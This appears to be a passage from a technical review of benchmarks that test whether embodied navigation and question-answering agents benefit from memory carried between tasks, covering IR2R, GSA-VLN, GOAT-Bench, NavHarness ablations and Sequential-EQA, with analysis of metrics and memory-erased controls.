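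Even an agent that gets lost on every instruction is shown every goal, so its memory can include places it would not have found by itself. A household robot would not always get such help. For their public leaderboard, Krantz and colleagues planned an oracle that takes the agent straight to the next starting point, because the usual oracle would reveal the private test goals. They rebuilt the unseen validation tours with this oracle and tested their best agent that did not rely on true object labels. It scored 48 on the rebuilt tours and 47 on the originals, so its result doesn't seem to have depended on being shown the goals.

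Krantz and colleagues calculated what an agent would see, and could therefore remember, if it followed every route in the continuous training tours perfectly. After 10 instructions, it would already have seen over half of the next route, on average, and over 70% of the area the whole tour covers.

### Scoring the whole tour

The main IVLN score measures how closely the agent's path matches the route in the instruction. For a single episode it is

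nDTW(R, Q) = exp(−DTW(R, Q) / (|R| · d))

R is the correct route and Q is the agent's path, each a series of points. Dynamic time warping (DTW) pairs the points of the two paths in order to minimize the total distance between paired points, while keeping the points in sequence. DTW(R, Q) is that total, |R| is the number of points on the correct route, and d is the maximum distance from the goal that counts as success. A perfect match scores 1. If d is 3 metres and each point on the route pairs with one point 3 metres away, the score is e^−1, or about 0.37. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100.

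The tour version, t-nDTW, joins all the correct routes in a tour into one long route and all the agent's paths into one long path. Points on the two can be matched only if they come from the same episode, so the agent gets no credit for following the wrong instruction's route. The oracle's movements don't count. The final score is an average over tours, weighted by the number of instructions in each.

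Scoring whole tours also removes the incentive to sacrifice the first episode to exploration. Suppose a tour has 100 equally long routes and an agent scores 50 on each. Writing each score as e^−c, the mismatch c is about 0.69. Now suppose the agent spends the first episode wandering all over the building, with a mismatch of 40, and uses what it saw to score 55 on the other 99 routes, where c is about 0.60. The average episode score rises to 54, because an episode can't score below zero however far the agent wanders. But t-nDTW depends on the average mismatch:

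(40 + 99 × 0.60) / 100 ≈ 0.99

e^−0.99 ≈ 0.37

The tour score therefore falls from 50 to 37.

A few very bad episodes can lower t-nDTW far more than they lower the average episode score. For example, the agent HAMT has an average episode score of 66 in unseen buildings but a t-nDTW of 50. This gap does not mean that HAMT got worse as its tours went on. A high t-nDTW also does not show that an agent improved, since it could have followed routes equally well from the first instruction to the last.

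### Past steps hurt, but maps helped

HAMT uses a neural network called a transformer to process the instruction, the current view and a record of the agent's steps in the current episode. In TourHAMT, Krantz and colleagues extended this record to include steps from earlier episodes. In unseen buildings, t-nDTW fell from 50 to 28. Further changes, such as retraining the part that processes the record and marking where each episode began, raised it only to 32. The success rate was 56% for HAMT and 38–39% for the TourHAMT versions.

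Krantz and colleagues suspect that HAMT handled the longer record poorly because it was trained on single episodes. TourHAMT also kept only the latest 50 steps, a small part of a long tour. The experiment is good evidence that this way of extending memory fails, but weak evidence about whether a complete record would help.

In the continuous version, three variants of a recurrent agent called CMA, each carrying over its internal state between episodes in a different way, scored 36 to 38, compared with 38 for the original, which started each episode afresh.

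Maps worked better. MAP-CMA replaces CMA's colour images with a top-down map that the agent builds as it moves. The map records which areas are occupied and labels them with 13 common categories. The labels are either the true ones from the simulator or ones that a network infers from camera input.

Krantz and colleagues trained separate agents with three kinds of map: maps erased after each episode, maps kept for a whole tour, and maps that were complete from the start. They then tested each agent with all three kinds. The table gives t-nDTW in unseen buildings.

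| Labels | Maps during training | Test: map erased each episode | Test: map kept for the tour | Test: complete map from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Single-episode | 42 | 43 | 43 |
| True | Whole-tour | 44 | 48 | 49 |
| True | Complete | 40 | 46 | 46 |
| Inferred | Single-episode | 43 | 42 | 43 |
| Inferred | Whole-tour | 44 | 47 | 46 |
| Inferred | Complete | 41 | 43 | 44 |

The first test column is a memory-erased control for the second. For agents trained with whole-tour maps, scores rose from 44 to 48 with true labels and from 44 to 47 with inferred ones, and success rates rose by 4 percentage points in both cases. This is good evidence that what the agents saw during earlier instructions helped them modestly in following new ones.

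The paper says the benefit holds across all label sources and training methods, but the table has an exception. With inferred labels, the score of the agent trained on single-episode maps fell from 43 to 42 when it kept its map, and its success rate fell from 33% to 29%. Krantz and colleagues give no error ranges for the map agents, so a 1-point difference may be due to chance. Still, both agents trained on single-episode maps gained little or nothing from a lasting map, which supports the paper's conclusion that agents have to learn to use one.

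Agents trained on complete maps of the tour scored about the same as those using maps built during it. They gained 1 point with true labels and lost 1 with inferred ones, so missing information was not their main limitation. The best agent with inferred labels was also far behind people, with an SPL of 0.32 compared with the 0.76 people reached on R2R's own test set.

### Six hundred instructions in one building

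Hong, Qiao and colleagues (2025) designed the GSA-VLN task, introduced in *General Scene Adaptation for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, to give agents longer exposure to each building, partly so that they could retrain themselves as they worked. An agent receives 600 instructions in each of 150 buildings, half of them homes and half other places, such as cinemas and shops. It can keep memories and adjust its weights, but it gets no feedback on whether it reached the goal.

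A neural network wrote the first drafts of the instructions. GPT-4 then corrected those that a navigation agent had failed to follow, and a language model rewrote some in the styles of television characters or typical users of the building. Fifteen people checked a small sample and judged that about 80% of the basic instructions described their routes accurately. Some failures may therefore result from inaccurate instructions.

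Hong and colleagues tested several ways of adapting to a building. These are the results in homes with basic instructions:

| Agent | What it carries between instructions | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | Nothing | 57.7% | 0.47 |
| DUET with back-translation | Weights retrained on instructions it generates for itself | 61.3% | 0.58 |
| TourHAMT | Past steps | 14.9% | 0.12 |
| OVER-NAV | A graph linking words from instructions to places | 22.3% | 0.17 |
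| GR-DUET | A graph of every place visited, with its images | 69.3% | 0.64 |

Hong and colleagues' own agent, GR-DUET, extends DUET, which builds a graph of the places it visits during an episode. GR-DUET keeps adding to the same graph for as long as it stays in the building. In buildings other than homes, this raised the success rate from 48.1% to 56.6%. TourHAMT did even worse than on IR2R, although HAMT without the added history had a 48% success rate in homes. Hong and colleagues attribute TourHAMT's poor results to histories much longer than those it was trained on.

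GR-DUET differs from DUET in training as well as memory, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of memory. GR-DUET was trained with complete graphs of the training buildings and with extra routes. Without either of these, it scored 56.8%, slightly below DUET. The graph helped only once the agent had learned to use it, as with the maps in MAP-CMA. *Towards Open Environments and Instructions* (2026) has since used the same dataset, with GR-DUET as one of its baselines.

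### Choosing what to recall

GR-DUET uses its whole graph at every decision, including rooms irrelevant to the current instruction. *Dream to Recall* proposes an agent called Memoir that retrieves only part of its memory. At each viewpoint, a network predicts the next places on the agent's route, up to five steps ahead. Memoir then searches for stored views that match the predicted places, and for earlier trips on which it made similar predictions.

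On the discrete IR2R benchmark, Memoir reached a t-nDTW of 66.9 in unseen buildings, compared with 54.8 for GR-DUET. A version with the same training but no retrieval scored 52.0, so most of Memoir's advantage came from using its memories. (These scores are not comparable with those for IR2R-CE, where the agent has to control its own small movements.)

Another experiment varied what the agent retrieved:

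| What the agent recalls | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 0.64 |
| Everything | 74.7% | 0.70 |
| A random selection | 75.8% | 0.70 |
| Memories that match the imagined route | 78.0% | 0.73 |
| Only memories that lead to the goal | 95.4% | 0.93 |

Recalling a random selection of memories worked about as well as recalling all of them, so the extra memories helped little. The last row is an upper bound that no real agent could reach in this way, because selecting only memories that lead to the goal requires knowing where the goal is. That selection also reveals much of the answer, so the 17-point gap above Memoir's success rate is a poor estimate of how much an agent could gain from better retrieval.

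*Dream to Recall* also tracks performance as the tours progress. Memoir and the version without memory performed equally well at first, and then Memoir pulled ahead. This is more direct evidence of learning from experience than a single score for the whole tour.

In seen buildings, the memories did not help Memoir, whose t-nDTW was 61.9 with retrieval and 63.9 without it. The seen tours average only 6.4 instructions, compared with 71.2 for the unseen ones, so the agent has little time to build useful memories. Its weights may also already contain much of what it could learn about these buildings.

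Retrieval also helped on Hong and colleagues' dataset. In homes with basic instructions, Memoir succeeded on 69.8% of tasks, compared with 63.0% for the version without retrieval. Memoir's lead over GR-DUET was much smaller than on IR2R. After hundreds of instructions in the same building, GR-DUET's graph is more complete, which may explain why selective retrieval adds less.

### Recent scores on IR2R-CE

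Progress on IR2R-CE was slow at first. OVER-NAV reached a t-nDTW of 50 in unseen buildings, 3 points above MAP-CMA. *SeqWalker* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then reached 52 with an agent that keeps its maps throughout a tour. The agent also splits instructions into phrases and turns back when its view doesn't match the next phrase. On a harder version of the benchmark, with longer instructions that cover several routes, removing the splitting lowered its score from 45 to 38. Better instruction-following may therefore explain some of its lead, and the paper doesn't report results with the maps erased between instructions.

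*NavHarness* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) reported much higher scores. In NavHarness, a general-purpose model controls the agent and has maps and written records that last from one instruction to the next. For comparison, the paper tested the same models in independent sessions, with a new conversation for each instruction and no outside memory.

| Model | Success: independent sessions / NavHarness | t-nDTW: independent sessions / NavHarness |
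|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29.0% / 45.1% | 36.9 / 43.2 |
| GPT-4o | 37.0% / 57.8% | 43.1 / 52.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.3% / 78.2% | 45.1 / 58.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.4% / 85.9% | 56.8 / 64.2 |

In independent sessions, GPT-6 Astra scored 56.8 on IR2R-CE, above SeqWalker's 52, the best earlier score in the comparison for a system that carries memory. Its success rate was almost twice SeqWalker's 36%. A high score on IR2R-CE is not evidence that an agent uses carried memory, even though the benchmark was designed to test this, because differences in how well systems follow a single instruction can outweigh any benefit from remembering earlier ones.

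This is partly because R2R instructions describe the route as well as the goal, so an agent that interprets directions and recognises landmarks well can succeed in a building it has never entered. Memory should help more when a request names only an object, as in the mug example, because the agent then has to work out where to look.

The ranking also depends on the measure. In independent sessions, Claude Opus 5 reached the goal far more often than SeqWalker but had a lower t-nDTW, 45.1 against 52. Its SPL was only 0.33 despite a success rate of 59.3%, so it often took long detours. Without NavHarness, only GPT-6 Astra beat SeqWalker's t-nDTW.

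NavHarness raised success by 16 to 21 percentage points for all four models. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, still gained 17.5 points, and its SPL rose from 0.54 to 0.76. With NavHarness, it completed every instruction in about 10 of the 36 tours, compared with about three in independent sessions. These were probably short tours, because if each instruction had an independent 85.9% chance of success, the model would complete a 50-instruction tour only about once in 2,000 tries.

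However, these gains do not measure the value of carried memory alone. NavHarness also builds a map within each task, can restart a search that is going badly, and checks whether the agent has finished before it stops. The independent sessions have none of these features. Zhao and colleagues isolate the effect of carried memory in experiments on another benchmark, GOAT-Bench.

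## GOAT-Bench: several goals in one house

Unlike R2R, GOAT-Bench gives the agent no route, only an object to find, so remembering where things are should help more. In *GOAT-Bench*, Khanna, Ramrakhya and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers study ALFRED and EmbodiedQA "in single episode settings". Like Krantz and colleagues, they wanted agents to improve as they get to know a building.

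### The task and its forerunner

A GOAT-Bench agent starts at a random point in an unfamiliar house and receives 5 to 10 goals, one at a time. Each goal is a category such as "couch", a description that picks out one object, or a photograph of the object. The agent has 500 actions per goal. When it stops or runs out of actions, it gets the next goal and continues from where it is, with its memory intact. Khanna and colleagues call the whole sequence an episode and each goal a subtask. But each goal is a task with its own score, so whatever the agent remembers from earlier goals is memory carried between tasks.

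The houses are scans of real homes. Agents train in 145 of them and are evaluated in 36 new ones. In the names of GOAT-Bench's test sets, "seen" and "unseen" refer to object categories, not to houses as in ALFRED. Most later researchers use the unseen set, which has 2,669 goals in 360 sequences, with ten sequences per house.

Wani, Patel and colleagues (2020) had already tested agents on several goals in a row in *MultiON*. Their agents had to find up to three coloured cylinders in a scanned building in a set order. An agent that passed the third cylinder on its way to the first would benefit from remembering where it was. A single wrong claim to have found a cylinder ended the episode as a failure.

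| MultiON agent | Success with 1 / 2 / 3 cylinders |
|---|---|
| Recurrent memory, no map | 62% / 24% / 10% |
| Builds a map of the cylinders it recognises | 79% / 51% / 22% |
| Receives a complete map at the start | 94% / 74% / 48% |

The agent without a map still had its recurrent state, so the first two rows compare two kinds of memory. The last row shows that forgetting was only part of the problem. The agent with the complete map had nothing to remember, yet it found all three cylinders only 48% of the time. If each cylinder were an independent trial, an agent with a 94% success rate would find all three 83% of the time.

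GOAT-Bench uses ordinary household objects and longer sequences, and a failed goal does not end the sequence. However, when Zhao and colleagues tested NavHarness on GOAT-Bench, they started every sequence with empty maps and records, even if the agent had already worked in the same house. The agent therefore enters each house ten times with no memory of earlier visits, and the benchmark measures learning over at most ten goals.

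### Erasing memory between goals

Khanna and colleagues ran memory-erased controls on two agents. The first builds a top-down map and stores images of each object it detects. It compares each new goal with the stored objects and, if one matches, plans a route to it. The second is a single recurrent network that carries its internal state from one goal to the next. SPL here and below is on a scale from 0 to 100.

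| Agent | Success, memory kept / erased | SPL, memory kept / erased |
|---|---|---|
| Map-based | 26.4% / 21.2% | 17.6 / 9.4 |
| Recurrent | 16.8% / 14.9% | 9.4 / 9.0 |

Erasing the map nearly halved the first agent's SPL but lowered its success rate by only 5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the agent used what it had found during earlier goals, mainly to shorten its routes. Khanna and colleagues attribute the drop in success to worse matching, because an agent with more stored objects can identify the right one more reliably.

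The recurrent agent's performance barely dropped. It often kept exploring when asked for an object it had already seen, so its internal state apparently held little usable information about the house.

The map's value shows in SPL but not in success rate. On the unseen set, the most successful of the ordinary agents used a separate network for each type of goal and kept no memory between goals. It reached 29.5% of its goals, compared with 24.9% for the map-based agent, but its SPL was 11.3, compared with 17.2. Recognising objects was a bigger obstacle than remembering them. When the simulator supplied true object labels, the map-based agent's success rate rose to 54.3%.

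### Do agents improve from one goal to the next?

Khanna and colleagues also plotted performance against the number of goals completed. The map-based agent's SPL rose from 12.4 to 18.7 over the first three goals and then levelled off, but its success rate did not improve. The recurrent agent's SPL rose from 5.6 to 10.6, and its success rate rose from 10.6% to 20.0%.

On these curves, the recurrent agent looks like the better learner. The memory-erased control suggests otherwise. An agent has no carried memory at its first goal, so erasing memory can only affect the later ones. Sequences average about 7.5 goals, which makes it possible to estimate the average SPL on later goals from the overall average and the score on the first:

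later goals = (7.5 × overall average − first goal) / 6.5

| Agent | First goal | Later goals, memory kept | Later goals, memory erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map-based | 12.4 | 18.4 | 8.9 |
| Recurrent | 5.6 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

The recurrent agent's SPL would have risen almost as much without carried memory. It is unclear why, since the map-based agent without memory did worse on later goals than on the first. Memory helped the map-based agent more than its curve suggests, roughly doubling its SPL on later goals. These estimates assume that the curves and the controls come from the same tasks, which the averages support. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence of learning unless researchers also plot the same agent with its memory erased.

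### How NavHarness works

NavHarness does not train the model that controls the robot. For each sequence of goals it works as follows:

1. **Starting a goal.** NavHarness opens a new conversation with the model and tells it to read the records of earlier goals before moving. These include a ledger, with one line for each finished goal, and a handover, a short note about the previous goal.
2. **Mapping.** A separate program estimates the robot's position from colour and depth images. It builds a map of each floor in 10-centimetre squares, marking each as free, blocked or unexplored. The model can name places on the map, save photographs of them and ask how long a route would be.
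3. **Searching.** The model alternates between looking, moving and consulting its files. It has 200 turns and 500 movements for each goal.
4. **Restarting.** If a search is going badly, the model can write a recovery note and hand over to a new conversation, once per goal. The note separates places that the robot has merely searched from places that it can rule out. The new conversation continues from the same spot with whatever remains of the budget.
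5. **Checking completion.** Before stopping, the model writes a handover describing where it searched and what it found. A second session of the same model then judges from the images whether the robot has reached the goal, without access to the first session's reasoning. If the two disagree, the robot gets one chance to continue. A final check after the robot stops labels the record as certified, not done or unresolved.
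6. **Writing house notes.** At the end of the sequence, another session condenses the records into an index, an overview of the house, notes on its rooms and advice on finding things.

The house notes did not affect the benchmark scores, because the next sequence started without them. They matter only in a separate, longer experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

### How much of the gain comes from carried memory

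Zhao and colleagues removed parts of NavHarness one at a time, using Claude Opus 5 on all 2,669 goals and averaging three runs.

| Version | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Full NavHarness | 81.5% | 55.0 |
| Map carried between goals, but not records | 71.8% | 41.8 |
| Records carried between goals, but not the map | 68.9% | 39.8 |
| Neither carried between goals | 66.8% | 37.4 |
| Independent sessions | 58.9% | 34.9 |
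| One continuous conversation | 54.9% | 32.8 |

In the memory-erased control (fourth row), the agent could still build a map, take notes, restart a search and check its work while pursuing a goal, but it lost its map and records before the next goal. Success fell by 14.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.4 to 16.9). Zhao and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole houses to account for clustering. The drop is strong evidence that Opus 5 used what it had learned during earlier goals.

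NavHarness scored 22.6 points more than independent sessions, and erasing its carried memory removed 14.7 of those points. Removing restarts lowered the score by 10.4 points, and removing the check before stopping lowered it by 5.4. The three losses total 30.5 points, more than the whole gain, because the parts overlap. The 7.9 points left after subtracting the memory loss are therefore not a reliable measure of what the other parts contribute.

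The map and the records were most useful together. Compared with carrying neither, carrying only the records added 2.1 points, only the map 5.0, and both 14.7. This is probably because a record placing the mirror in the guest room is of limited use if the robot has lost its map of the way there.

One continuous conversation did worst, even though it kept earlier images and messages. Zhao and colleagues suggest that old goals and observations competed with current ones. The earlier material was probably still available in sequences of 10 or fewer goals, since the model's context window filled up only after about 20 goals in their illustration of a longer run. The model apparently had trouble picking out the information it needed from everything it had kept.

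The timing of memory searches also mattered. In another comparison, success fell from 81.5% to 74.5% when software searched the historical records on a fixed schedule and gave the model up to five excerpts, instead of letting the model choose what to read.

With the full NavHarness system, GPT-4o reached 78.3% of its goals, while the much newer GPT-6 Astra reached 65.1% in independent sessions. This suggests that the surrounding system can matter more than the model on GOAT-Bench. NavHarness raised GPT-6 Astra's score to 83.7% and its SPL from 40.1 to 62.3.

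Even so, GPT-6 Astra with NavHarness completed every goal in only 36.9% of sequences. If goals were independent trials, its 83.7% success rate would produce about 28% complete sequences. The actual figure is higher because failures cluster, but carried memory may not be the cause, since failures also cluster in independent sessions. In those sessions, the model completed 13.6% of sequences, compared with the roughly 5% expected from its success rate. Some houses or sets of goals are probably easier than others.

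Zhao and colleagues also report that, in a single run, NavHarness succeeded on 72% of first goals in a sequence and an average of about 80% of later ones. These figures are consistent with a test of only 36 sequences, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and the memory-erased control is much better evidence.

### Ten sequences in the same house

To test memory over a longer period, Zhao and colleagues joined the ten GOAT-Bench sequences for each house into one deployment, spread over several simulated days. At the start of each sequence, they moved the robot to a new location, as if someone had switched it off and restarted it there. They compared two versions of NavHarness, both using Opus 5, in all 36 houses. Both versions kept their maps and detailed records throughout, but only one wrote house notes.

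With house notes, success rose from 72.8% to 80.5% and SPL from 36.5 to 44.3. In one task, for example, the goal was a dresser "above the staircase handrail". The version without notes repeatedly went upstairs to look for it, but the dresser was on the floor where the robot had started, in a room with freezers. The version with notes had one linking that description to the right dresser, and went to it.

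This experiment shows that condensing records is better than only accumulating them, but not that remembering a house across ten sequences is better than forgetting it after each one. In the standard benchmark, Opus 5 worked in the same houses and lost its memory after every sequence, yet it scored 81.5% with an SPL of 55.0, both higher than in the long deployment with notes.

The two results are not a controlled comparison. One complication is that the program tracking the robot's position sometimes started a new coordinate system after a restart, so places saved on earlier days no longer lined up with the current map. In one house, the robot re-placed its named markers 29 times, 13 of them after a shift in the coordinates. In its notes, the robot usually attributed the problem to "drift" in the markers, which led it to treat some correct markers as unreliable. Testing an otherwise identical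 version that erased everything between sequences would show whether the older memories helped or did harm.

### How false records spread

Carried memory can also preserve mistakes. When Opus 5 claimed to have reached a goal, it was wrong 17% of the time. The final check caught about 70% of these false claims, but the rest, 5.2% of all claims, were recorded as certified successes. The check also rejected some true claims, 4.1% of the total.

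In one house, the robot had to find a dresser next to an armchair. It stopped at a small chest with a lamp on it, and the check accepted this. The next goal was any dresser. The robot was already beside the chest, so it stopped without moving and failed again. This time the judging session gave an uncertain verdict that the object looked more like a nightstand, but this did not change the earlier record. The house notes listed the chest as a certified dresser, and on a later day that note led the robot 26 steps off course.

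After a false record, NavHarness reached the next goal 66.7% of the time, compared with 82.7% after a true one. A difficult house can cause both a false claim and a failure at the next goal, so this difference does not measure the harm done by false records.

Detailed records can sometimes help the robot recover from a mistake caused by its house notes. In another house, the notes mentioned only one mirror, and the robot went to it although the goal photograph showed a different one. It then searched its older records and found that an earlier attempt had failed just before checking a wall behind an open door. The right mirror was there, and the robot succeeded after 468 steps. The version without house notes was not misled and needed only 156 steps.

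Nothing in the house moves in GOAT-Bench, so an agent's correct record of where things are stays correct. *Lifelong small-object navigation in changing object layouts* (2026) introduces LiSoNav-Eval, a benchmark in which objects move between rounds. Each sequence has three or four rounds in the same home, with two or three small objects to find in each. The agent therefore has to decide whether to trust what it remembers, and the benchmark reports success on moved objects separately.

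### Newer systems and scores

Published GOAT-Bench scores often come from different versions of the test. *CGFM-Nav* (2026) uses only the first sequence in each house, which gives 278 goals instead of 2,669, and several other systems are also tested this way. The stated rules for success also differ. Khanna and colleagues require the agent to stop within 1 metre of the object, while *CGFM-Nav* gives the official threshold as 0.25 metres from an approved viewpoint. Many systems also receive the robot's exact position from the simulator, whereas NavHarness has to estimate it.

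If an agent remembers a house through object labels or photographs, a white robe that its detector misses never enters the list of objects, and a photograph may show the robe from a poor angle. *GSMem* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead stores the house as a 3D model made of many small coloured blobs, using a technique called Gaussian splatting, so the agent can produce images from places its camera has never been.

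When GSMem receives a goal, it looks for promising regions using its list of objects and the numerical descriptions attached to the blobs. It considers 108 camera positions around each region and picks one with a clear view. A vision-language model then examines the image from that position, so the agent can, in effect, look at a room again without walking back to it.

GSMem reached 67.2% of goals on the full unseen set. In an experiment on a tenth of the set, success fell from 71.1% to 68.4% when Lu and colleagues removed the step that chooses the best viewpoint. This difference of about seven goals is only weak evidence for the benefit of a second look. GSMem also scored higher on the subset than on the full set, so subset scores may not be a reliable guide to full-set performance.

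| System | Model | Test | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSMem | GPT-4o | Full unseen set | 67.2% | 46.9 |
| NavHarness | GPT-4o | Full unseen set | 78.3% | 57.1 |
| EmbodiedBrain | Qwen3.8-27B | Unseen set | 66.5% | 46.1 |
| NavHarness | Qwen3.8-27B | Full unseen set | 71.7% | 48.2 |
| NavHarness | GPT-6 Astra | Full unseen set | 83.7% | 62.3 |
| RoboAtlas | – | Unseen set | 90.6% | 53.4 |
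| EvoLife | GPT-6 Astra | 50 sequences, with a guide | 99.3% | 81.9 |

*EmbodiedBrain* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent that keeps a map and a store of objects and rooms for as long as it stays in a house, but clears its plans and task notes before each new goal. The agent beat every system in the paper's comparison, which did not include NavHarness. NavHarness scored about 5 points higher with the same model.

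The last two results, both reported in *Ask to Evolve* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), are above NavHarness's success rate. RoboAtlas, included there for comparison, reached more goals than NavHarness but had a lower SPL, so it took less direct routes. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives RoboAtlas an average route efficiency of about 0.59 on successful goals, compared with 0.74 for NavHarness with GPT-6 Astra.

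Sheng and colleagues' own system, EvoLife, completed every goal in 47 of 50 sequences. However, its agent could question a guide, a second copy of the model that had access to the target's location and the shortest route to it. The agent asked an average of 1.18 questions per goal. These could include whether it had arrived, which made recognising the right object much easier. On another object-search benchmark, success fell from 100% to 69% when Sheng and colleagues made the agent stop the first time it asked for this confirmation.

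EvoLife's GOAT-Bench score therefore cannot be compared directly with the others, and it does not show how much the agent's memory contributed. Sheng and colleagues tested memory separately on 100 R2R instructions. Without the guide, the agent succeeded on 86% of them on a first visit, with an SPL of 63.7. When it repeated the instructions with memories from an earlier visit, it succeeded on all of them, with an SPL of 93.3. But the tasks were identical, and the memories included the guide's answers from the earlier visit.

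## OpenEQA and Sequential-EQA: recorded and carried memory in question answering

A GOAT-Bench agent needs to remember where things are, but a question-answering agent can be asked about almost any detail of a house, such as whether the microwave door was open, and can't know in advance which details will matter. OpenEQA (2024) and Sequential-EQA (July 2026) study this problem with the same questions. OpenEQA either gives the agent a recording of the place or makes it explore from scratch. Sequential-EQA asks all the questions about a place in a row and lets the agent keep its own memory between them.

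### OpenEQA's two settings

The original EmbodiedQA agent chose its answer from a fixed list. *OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) lets agents answer in their own words. It has 1,636 questions about more than 180 real places, including homes and offices. People watched a recorded walk through each place, imagined they were users of an AI assistant, and wrote two questions in each of seven categories, such as recognising objects, locating them and reasoning about space. Two other people then checked each question against the recording, and the researchers dropped any that seemed ambiguous, unanswerable or wrongly answered.

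In the recorded setting, the agent receives a question and the recording, and answers without moving. In the exploration setting, it starts where the recording started, in a simulated copy of the place, and has to look around. The recorded setting uses all 1,636 questions, while the exploration setting uses only the 557 about scanned homes from a collection called HM3D. A script controlled the camera for the recordings in those homes.

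GPT-4 compares each answer with one written by a person and gives it a mark σ from 1 to 5. The overall score is

C = (1/N) Σ (σ_i − 1)/4 × 100%

A mark of 5 counts as 100%, a 3 as 50% and a 1 as zero, so a score of 50% does not necessarily mean that half the answers were right. On a sample of 300 answers, GPT-4's marks correlated at 0.909 with those of human judges, who agreed with one another only slightly more closely (0.91 to 0.93). In the exploration setting, Majumdar and colleagues also report an efficiency score, which lowers a mark when the agent takes longer than the scripted walk.

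| Agent | Recording, all questions | Recording, HM3D questions | Exploration, HM3D questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, question only | 33.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4 with a list of objects and their positions | 36.5% | 34.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4 with image captions | 43.6% | 40.0% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4V with images | 49.6% | 46.6% | 41.8% |
| People | 86.8% | 85.1% | 85.1% |

The human score for exploration comes from people who watched the recordings instead of exploring, and the same result appears in both HM3D columns. It shows that the questions are answerable, but does not measure how well a person would do when searching an unfamiliar house for the answer.

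On the HM3D questions, which were used in both settings, GPT-4V scored about 5 points lower when it explored than when it was given a recording. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference may be due to chance. The exploring agent toured the house without regard to the question and then answered from the images it had collected, so in effect it made its own recording first.

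As with EmbodiedQA, a model given no images did surprisingly well. Some of the other scores also include blind answers, because when an agent declined to answer, the researchers substituted the answer its language model gave without images. The GPT-4 agents that worked from captions or object lists declined up to 55% of the time, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they used what the camera saw.

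These are 2024 results, and later agents have done better. *3D-Mem* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) scored 57.2% in the recorded setting with GPT-4o, using an average of 3.1 images per question. GPT-4o scored 48.1% with a similar number of evenly spaced images, so choosing the right images matters a lot. In the exploration setting, *3D-Mem* scored 53.3% on all 557 questions and 52.6% on a subset of 184 that many researchers use to save money. *FAST-EQA* also uses the subset, but claims the best accuracy only on two other benchmarks. The best exploration score from 2026 appears to be 65.6%, which *HIMM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached with GPT-4o. That is about 20 points below the human score, but GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the newest models could well do better.

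### Why a supplied recording is not the agent's own memory

In the benchmark's recorded setting, the agent answers from supplied history, a recording made by a person or a script. Meta's *Embodied AI* describes this as answering from the agent's "recollection of past experiences", which would better fit smart glasses that had been recording their owner's day.

In OpenEQA's recorded setting, the agent therefore doesn't have to gather any evidence. The question writers worked from the recordings, so the evidence is always in them. *BridgeEQA* (2025) describes the observations in this setting as containing all the required images. A robot that had to explore for itself could skip the kitchen and have no picture of the mug on the counter.

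The agent also doesn't have to store anything, because it gets the question and the whole recording together. If the question is about a mug, it can search the recording for one. A household robot with limited storage has to decide what to keep before it knows what its owner will ask.

The recorded setting is still useful for testing how well an agent stores and searches a long record. *Spatiotemporal Knowledge Graphs as Persistent Scene Memory for Embodied Question Answering* (2025), for example, uses it to test whether a memory designed to persist preserves useful details from a video.

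### Sequential-EQA: the same questions with memory kept

Cai and colleagues grouped OpenEQA's questions by scene, shuffled each group once and gave every agent the questions in the same order. Most scenes have 10 to 13 questions. Each agent answered them twice, once with its memory erased before every question and once with its memory carried over unchanged. The researchers froze the agents' weights and did not adapt any agent to long sequences, because they wanted to test whether existing memory designs would work as they were.

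They define two measures:

memory advantage = SR_mem − SR

step advantage = (PL − PL_mem) / PL × 100%

SR is the average answer score and PL is the distance travelled, both with memory erased. SR_mem and PL_mem are the same quantities with memory kept. Suppose an agent scores 40% and travels 10 metres per question with memory erased, but scores 50% and travels 6 metres with memory kept. Its memory advantage is 10 percentage points, and its step advantage, which measures distance rather than the number of steps, is 40%. Both measures use the memory-erased results as a control.

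| Agent | What it carries to the next question | Score, memory erased / kept | Memory advantage, in points | Metres per question, erased / kept | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreEQA | A floor map | 43.8% / 46.5% | 2.7 | 84.3 / 84.3 | 0.0% |
| MemoryEQA | Images with positions and descriptions | 61.0% / 62.4% | 1.4 | 43.6 / 43.9 | −0.5% |
| UniNavid | A network's internal state | 36.4% / 37.3% | 0.9 | 12.2 / 12.4 | −1.5% |
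| 3D-Mem | Images linked to objects and their positions | 25.5% / 58.8% | 33.3 | 5.6 / 2.6 | 53.3% |

ExploreEQA's map records where the agent can walk and which areas it has not yet explored. A vision-language model rates how likely each unexplored area is to help answer the current question. After the agent answered a question about the mug, the map would show that it had been in the kitchen, but not what it had seen there.

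MemoryEQA stores much more. Each entry has an image, the camera's position, a written description and a numerical summary that the agent uses to retrieve it. Cai and colleagues suggest that MemoryEQA gained little because the entries accumulate as separate events, which makes the relevant ones harder to find as the sequence goes on.

UniNavid is a single network that turns a short run of images and a question directly into movements. It has no separate memory store, so anything it remembers is in its internal state. Its developers trained it on episodes that each started afresh, so a history covering several questions is unlike anything in its training data. TourHAMT had a similar problem with long tours.

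3D-Mem detects the objects in its images and estimates where each one is. It then keeps a small set of images that together cover all the objects, preferring images that show several at once. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it kept about 11 of every 40 images. When a question arrives, a vision-language model picks the most relevant kinds of object from a list of those found so far. The agent then looks only at images that contain them, about three on average. 3D-Mem also keeps a view towards each unexplored area, so the model can choose between answering and looking further.

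In one house, 3D-Mem answered one of three questions correctly when its memory was erased and all three when its memory was kept. One question asked for the colour of the smoke detector. With its memory erased, 3D-Mem gave an answer about a coat closet, but with its memory kept, it answered correctly using images from its first search.

Cai and colleagues write that the weaker forms of memory "substantially" reduced navigation without improving accuracy. The agents often spent less time navigating, but in the table only 3D-Mem travelled a shorter distance.

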